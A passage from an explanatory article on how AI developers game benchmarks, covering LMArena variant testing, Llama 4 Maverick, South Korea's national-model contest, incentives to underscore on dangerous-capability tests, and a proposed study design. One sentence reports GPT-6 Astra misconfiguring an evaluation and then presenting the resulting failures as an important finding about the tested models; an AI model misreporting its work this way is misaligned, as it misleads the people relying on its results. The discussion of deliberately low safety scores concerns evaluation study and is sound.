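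Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. If the standard deviation is 15 points for their true scores and 11 points for the luck in 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 29 points above the average. About 10 of these points are luck and will disappear with new votes, but the other 19 will remain because visitors prefer that variant.

Whether those 19 points count as gaming depends on what you think the votes should measure. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the Arena's visitors want what other users want, but less so if the winning variant is merely chattier or better at the puzzles visitors like to ask. New votes can't show which is the case, because they come from the same kind of visitors.

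LMArena revised its policy in May 2025. The new policy explicitly allows every developer to test several variants before release (LMArena, 2025). If a developer has tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score is "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although luck alone could still add 10 to 17 points to its score. Singh and colleagues had recommended setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanently publishing every score, which would let readers correct for the selection themselves.

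### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its model Maverick rose to second place on the Arena leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they did not find it that good. The ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the public one, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The Arena's operators said that week that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025).

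Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

The Maverick case is stronger evidence than any of the statistical comparisons. It doesn't require an estimate of what the score would have been without gaming, because the score belonged to a different model. A former senior employee has also said why the team did it, which researchers can hardly ever learn from scores. But the case became known through puzzled users and an interview, and it involves one company and one family of models. Comparing Maverick's Arena score with its scores on other tests would have shown a gap, but specialisation could have explained it as well as gaming could.

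### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Developers whose models appear on the Arena receive some of its visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The shares differ partly because the Arena shows some models much more often than others, each private variant collects more questions, and a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question the model receives.

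LMArena disputes a related figure, saying that the study puts the share of open models at 8.8% when the true share is 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The study reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which adds up to 38.6%.

Arena data can be useful for gaming because some questions recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain, they trained a Cohere model three times, varying only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, and on MMLU.

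| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against a model from Meta more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment shows that the Arena data caused the gain. The MMLU score is weak evidence that the gain is specific to the benchmark, because practice answering people's questions may make a model better at answering questions in general without teaching it the facts that MMLU tests. Questions from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better comparison.

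LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because an AI model judges the answers instead of human visitors. Scores on the two agree very closely across ordinary models, but a model trained on Arena data might please the AI judge more than it pleases people. The 26-point gain is therefore good evidence that training on the data helps with questions of this type, but only a rough guide to how far a model would climb on the leaderboard. The experiment also can't show whether any of the large developers trained on the data in this way.

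Developers can get unequal access to fixed benchmarks too. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised a result on it. They kept the funding secret until the announcement, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity its competitors lacked, but it is not evidence that OpenAI used that opportunity.

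### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores found little difference between what developers reported and what an outsider measured. But a developer can report a correct score and still make a misleading comparison. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra included a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. OpenAI had used an adapter that lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, so the score may be fair. But some of the improvement over the older models could come from the change in conditions, and running them with the same adapter would show how much.

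Agreement between a developer's score and an outsider's is also of limited value if the benchmark is faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. It lacked the information to judge the other four.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff grade the results against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% means the model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round of 11 tasks. Benchmarks with short, checkable answers rarely reveal the kind of mistakes these models made. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing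 so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented this as an important finding about those models.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published results for the two companies' newer models, which were roughly tied on its benchmark index. On the office tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. OpenAI had announced its model under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), presumably without Epoch AI's requirements in mind.

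The 17 points could mean that OpenAI's benchmark scores are inflated, or that the benchmarks leave out some of the skills used in real work. Hong and colleagues list training for the benchmark among the reasons why scores run ahead of real work, but they also mention that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that models did worse on open-ended tasks. If the index mostly measures mathematics, programming and reasoning, two models can tie on it and still differ in their ability to design a clear chart.

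Chance could also account for much of the difference. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on an average of 11 tasks would be about 17 points. The timing also counts slightly against the gaming explanation. The previous versions of the two models were close on the index and tied on the office tasks, so gaming would explain the difference only if OpenAI's scores had become much more inflated within a single release.

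On another set of new tasks, which Kan and colleagues built from professional work in eleven fields, the ranking was reversed, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2. An investigator who treated Epoch AI's office tasks as the true measure of quality would therefore suspect OpenAI of gaming, but might suspect Anthropic after using Kan and colleagues' tasks instead. To connect either gap with gaming, the investigator would have to show that the suspected model does worse on fresh versions of the index's own benchmarks.

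## When benchmark scores bring money or access

When a government awards resources partly by benchmark score, the incentive to raise scores has a known start date, unlike ordinary commercial pressure. There is also a list of participants and a published rule for how much each point is worth. South Korea has run such a programme since June 2025.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

The programme is meant to produce a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. Its target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams, gave them access to processors and planned to eliminate some teams in rounds.

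Benchmarks already made up 40 of the 100 points in the first round, which ended in January 2026. Two teams dropped out, but one of them, Naver Cloud, did so because it failed the rule requiring independent technology (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). The ministry then recruited the startup Motif Technologies as a replacement.

The second round was closer. The ministry at first published only the averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams. It released every team's scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them, and Kim Mi-jeong (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported the full breakdown.

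| Part of the evaluation (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Heads of AI startups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

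The international index comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ran the models itself at the ministry's request. The index combined nine tests, including GPQA-Diamond. The NIA, a government agency, supplied the Korean benchmark, which covers seven areas, including mathematics, safety and the Korean language.

The ministry eliminated Motif, which had the best result on the international index and the worst on everything else. Each of the other three teams received six months' use of processors that would cost about 40 billion won to rent, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) of the news site iNews24. A third round is due to leave two finalists in February 2027. In March the government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

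### What a point was worth

Motif objected to the scoring formula. It had scored 47 on the international index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, but its 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four points in the evaluation (Lee Gyu-lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). This seems to be because the formula awards a quarter of a point for each point on the index, a rule that fits the published figures.

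At that rate, gaming the index could hardly have saved Motif. It finished 3.2 points behind LG, so it would have needed about 13 more index points, bringing it to 60 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 61. But the three survivors finished within 1.6 points of one another, or less than seven index points. No team could know before the round how the experts and users would judge its model, so a few extra index points were worth having.

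Without the two user panels, Motif would have had 51.7 points and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The ministry was right that the panel of ordinary citizens alone did not change the result, since Motif would still have come last without it.

The users judged a service as well as a model, so Motif's weak user scores don't by themselves show that its high index score was inflated. Ahn Kwang-seop (2026), a columnist for ZDNet Korea, attributes the weak scores to Motif's interface, its reliability and how easy it was to reach. Motif also asked whether the users had known which company's model they were testing. If they had, Motif, a startup with about 30 employees, was at a disadvantage against two of the country's best-known companies.

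Ahn sees the contest as the government choosing a long-term AI supplier. On this view it made sense to count distribution as well as performance, but distribution can become a target too. Upstage agreed to buy the operator of the web portal Daum, partly to bring its model to the public, and the experts counted this in its favour. Ahn thinks the main motive for the purchase was probably Upstage's planned stock-market listing. He also points out that a company putting its model on its own portal is weaker evidence of demand than another company choosing the model.

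### A supplier of training data

The dispute over gaming began with AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and sells data and training methods to improve them. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) of iNews24 cites people in the industry who say AfterQuery approached teams in the programme and offered to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. They place the approaches around the time of ICML, a machine-learning conference held in South Korea in July 2026.

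AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model. It advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Two were in the index at the time: Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and τ³-Banking, which tests tool use in banking. A third had been in an earlier version of the index. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told Seo that the company had bought data on many kinds of agent tasks to make the model more useful, and that the scores rose because the model became more capable.

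The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate the allegation. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the allegation out of its evaluation. This finding is evidence against the cruder kinds of contamination, but much weaker evidence against training for a type of task. People in the industry also objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, which can't show how the developer trained it.

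One of Motif's competitors made a more useful suggestion, telling Jang Yu-mi and colleagues (2026) of ZDNet Korea that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the work with AfterQuery. That would show how much the data had raised the scores, but not whether the gain was specific to the benchmarks. To test that, someone would have to run both versions of the model on new agent tasks too. If the scores rose by ten points on Terminal-Bench and by nine on new command-line tasks, Lim would have a good case, but a rise of only two on the new tasks would be hard to explain as a general improvement.

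The existing results can't replace this experiment. Motif came last on the Korean benchmark, but only 0.7 points behind the leader, and Lim says the company put less effort into Korean. LG had the best benchmark results of the first round, with 33.6 of 40 points, and then the lowest score on the international index. That drop isn't necessarily a sign of gaming, because both the tests and the model had changed. LG had greatly enlarged its model, and Ahn Se-jun and Seo (2026) quote its explanation that the slower improvement was a necessary stage on the way to a frontier model.

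Ahn Kwang-seop proposes changing the test to detect gaming. He notes that the four teams averaged 87% of the available points on the Korean benchmark but only 38% on the international index, and concludes that Korean models do well on familiar tests and badly on unfamiliar ones. But the international index is much harder, as GPT-6 Astra's score of 61 suggests. Ahn gives Motif's score of 47 more weight because the index had recently changed. This is less reassuring since AfterQuery had advertised results on two of the index's current tests.

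Artificial Analysis changed the index again on 4 September 2026 and raised the weight of hidden tests from 20% to 40%. Its co-founder George Cameron told Jang (2026) that the change was not a response to the Motif affair. One can still use it as a rough check by comparing how far Motif's model moved with how far models with similar previous scores moved. A fall would be ambiguous, however, because the new version also added a test of office work. The day before the change, GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day it ranked second overall, although the model itself had not changed. A study of gaming should therefore track scores on the individual tests rather than the index.

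The teams still in the contest wanted less weight on benchmarks in the third round. Seo (2026) collected proposals, including one from Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University to use international indices only as a pass mark or for at most 20 to 30% of the score. He warned that the national budget would otherwise be optimised for a foreign leaderboard. One participant fairly objected that reducing the weight of benchmarks gives more weight to the experts' scores, and outsiders know even less about how the experts arrive at those.

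### Prizes, contracts and investors

Prizes also tie money to a score by a formal rule. ARC Prize, which began in 2024, promised its grand prize to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of visual puzzles. The date and the threshold are clear, but the large laboratories would make a poor comparison group because those who could win were mostly independent programmers and small research groups. Programs had to run without internet access, and winners had to publish their code. These rules shut out commercial models that run only on their developers' servers.

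A public tender that required a minimum score could be more informative. It would have a publication date and a list of bidders, and a score just above the minimum would be worth far more than one just below it. An unusual number of models barely passing would suggest gaming if other tests of the same ability showed no such cluster. But bidders could also produce the cluster honestly, by working on a model until it passed and then stopping.

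Investors and private customers may well reward a high rank on a leaderboard, but no rule sets how much a rank is worth or when they started to care. If a company raises money after a good result, the score, the model itself or the team that built it may have attracted the investors. Pressure from investors and customers also affects laboratories outside any formal programme, so comparing them with participants can measure only the effect of the programme's additional reward.

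### When a low score pays

Some rules give developers a reason to want low scores. Several developers' safety policies require stronger safeguards or a more restricted release for a model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to consider benchmark results when they decide whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. That decision usually depends on the amount of computing power used in training, which weakens the incentive to score low.

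Gaming such a test would mean making the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a rule restricts the release of any model that scores 50% or more. A model scores 46% on the official test and 58% on a fresh, equally difficult test that its developer could not prepare for. The gap of −12 points would be suspicious because it favors the developer, as a positive gap does on an advertised benchmark.

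A developer could also easily get a low score by giving the model poor instructions or few attempts. An independent evaluator should then get a higher score than the developer, whereas on a benchmark used to sell products, one would expect the developer's score to be higher.

A low score by itself is poor evidence, because a model may refuse to answer dangerous questions and a grader may count the refusals as errors. If the model refuses equally often on both tests, the refusals roughly cancel in the gap between their scores. An investigator also has to analyze benchmarks that bring money separately from those that bring restrictions. If a rule raised scores by 6 points on the first kind and lowered them by 6 on the second, the average over both would show no effect.

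### A study with fifteen laboratories

The citation studies suggest a way to study a programme like the Korean one. In a hypothetical example, a government offers computing time to laboratories and renews it partly based on their scores on one named public benchmark. Five laboratories take part, and ten that make similar models do not.

Independent testers take each laboratory's last two models from before the announcement and its first two from after it, 60 in all. They run every model under identical conditions on the named benchmark and on a fresh test of equal difficulty. The fresh test is finished only after the last model has been trained.

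For each laboratory, the testers calculate how much the gap between its public and fresh scores has changed since the announcement.

| | Change in the gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five participants | 7, 6, 5, 5, 2 | 5 |
| Ten outsiders | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 | 1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 − 1 = 4 points. If each test has 1,000 questions and the errors are independent, the margin of error from the questions alone is about 2 points, so an effect this large should be visible.

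For a permutation test, the number of ways to choose five of the fifteen laboratories is

$$\binom{15}{5} = 3003.$$

In seven of the 3003 possible selections, including the real one, the chosen laboratories average at least 5 points, so the p-value is 7/3003, or about 0.002. It would have been 1/3003 if every participant's gap had grown more than every outsider's, whereas the comparison of Italy with ten other countries could not give a p-value below 1/11.

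The researchers should publish a plan before they see any scores, naming the laboratories, the benchmark, the models to be included and the calculation. Otherwise they could try ten benchmarks and report only the one that suggested gaming. Even if no laboratory had gamed anything, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

A positive result would be more convincing if two further predictions held. A similar public benchmark that the programme doesn't count should show a smaller extra gap or none. The gap should also shrink again in a laboratory's later models after the government eliminates the laboratory, because it has lost the reward. In the Korean case, the next models from Motif and from the two teams that left in January could test this. If stakes matter to laboratories as they seemed to for Italian professors, teams that expect to finish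 close to the cut should also respond more than teams that expect to clear it easily.

### How the study could still mislead

The 3,003 choices are equally likely only if a lottery decides who takes part. In practice, laboratories apply and the government selects among them. A laboratory eager for public recognition may already have been paying increasing attention to benchmarks, in which case its gap would have grown anyway. Unsuccessful applicants are a better comparison group than laboratories that never applied, because they also wanted the reward. Better still, the government could choose by lottery among applicants that its judges rate almost equally.

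The laboratories may also not be independent of one another. If all five participants are Korean and the ten outsiders are from two other countries, anything that affects Korean laboratories in those months will look like an effect of the programme. For example, the programme may have attracted AfterQuery, or the company may have come for the conference and sold the same data to any laboratory it met there. In the second case, one sales trip could produce five large gaps. With exposure decided by country, a permutation test would have only three countries to rearrange, and its smallest possible p-value would be 1/3. The study therefore needs non-participants from the same country, or participants from several countries.

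Copying causes the opposite error. If the outsiders buy the same data or train on the participants' published outputs, and the outsiders' average change rises from 1 point to 3, the estimate falls from 4 points to 2 even though the participants did nothing differently.

Participants may also act before the announcement. According to Edaily, South Korea's ministry revises the development goals every six months and settles the criteria for each round with the teams. The teams therefore know what will count before the public does. If 2 of the participants' 5 points had already appeared in the models from before the announcement, the estimate would again be only 2. To avoid this, the "before" models should come from before the consultations.

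These revisions create another difficulty, because a benchmark may count for only one round. The ministry's Kim Kyung-man told reporters that agents, hard reasoning and programming had become more important while the second round was still under way, and that the third would use a "moving target" (Seo (2026)). Changing the benchmarks is sensible if the aim is a useful model, but the testers would have to keep running each one after the ministry had dropped it.

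Finally, laboratories change what they release. SK Telecom's model grew from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion between the two rounds. A stronger model may benefit less from leaked answers, so its gap can shrink even if its developer games the benchmark more. A laboratory could also release one model for the contest and another for customers, or stop releasing models after a defeat. The plan should count every general-purpose model above a certain size and keep eliminated laboratories among the participants, so that the study doesn't compare only the laboratories that remain.

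### Records that funders would have to keep

Fresh tests have to be newer than the models, but by the time someone has written one, developers may have withdrawn the older models. A funder would therefore have to save every submitted model, or at least guarantee that independent testers can run it for several years. It would also need to keep:

- the prompts, tools and number of attempts in each test, and the result for every question
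- the date on which each team first learned of each criterion, including drafts
- the names and scores of all applicants, including those it turned down
- the outside suppliers of training data, with scores from before and after their work

The last item could be confidential, as long as an independent researcher had access to it. If the ministry had required it from the start, the argument about AfterQuery might have been settled in an afternoon.

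South Korea has made public only part of this. The ministry published each team's score on the five parts of the second-round evaluation, and Artificial Analysis used the same procedure for all four models. But the experts' scores are given only as totals, and the ministry did not plan to publish the individual results until Motif asked. Park Seung-hee, an executive at Nara Knowledge Information, has proposed recording the exact model version and surrounding system tested, so that others can repeat the evaluation. The third round would be a convenient place to start, since only three teams remain and the judges are due to evaluate their next models before the finalists are chosen in February.
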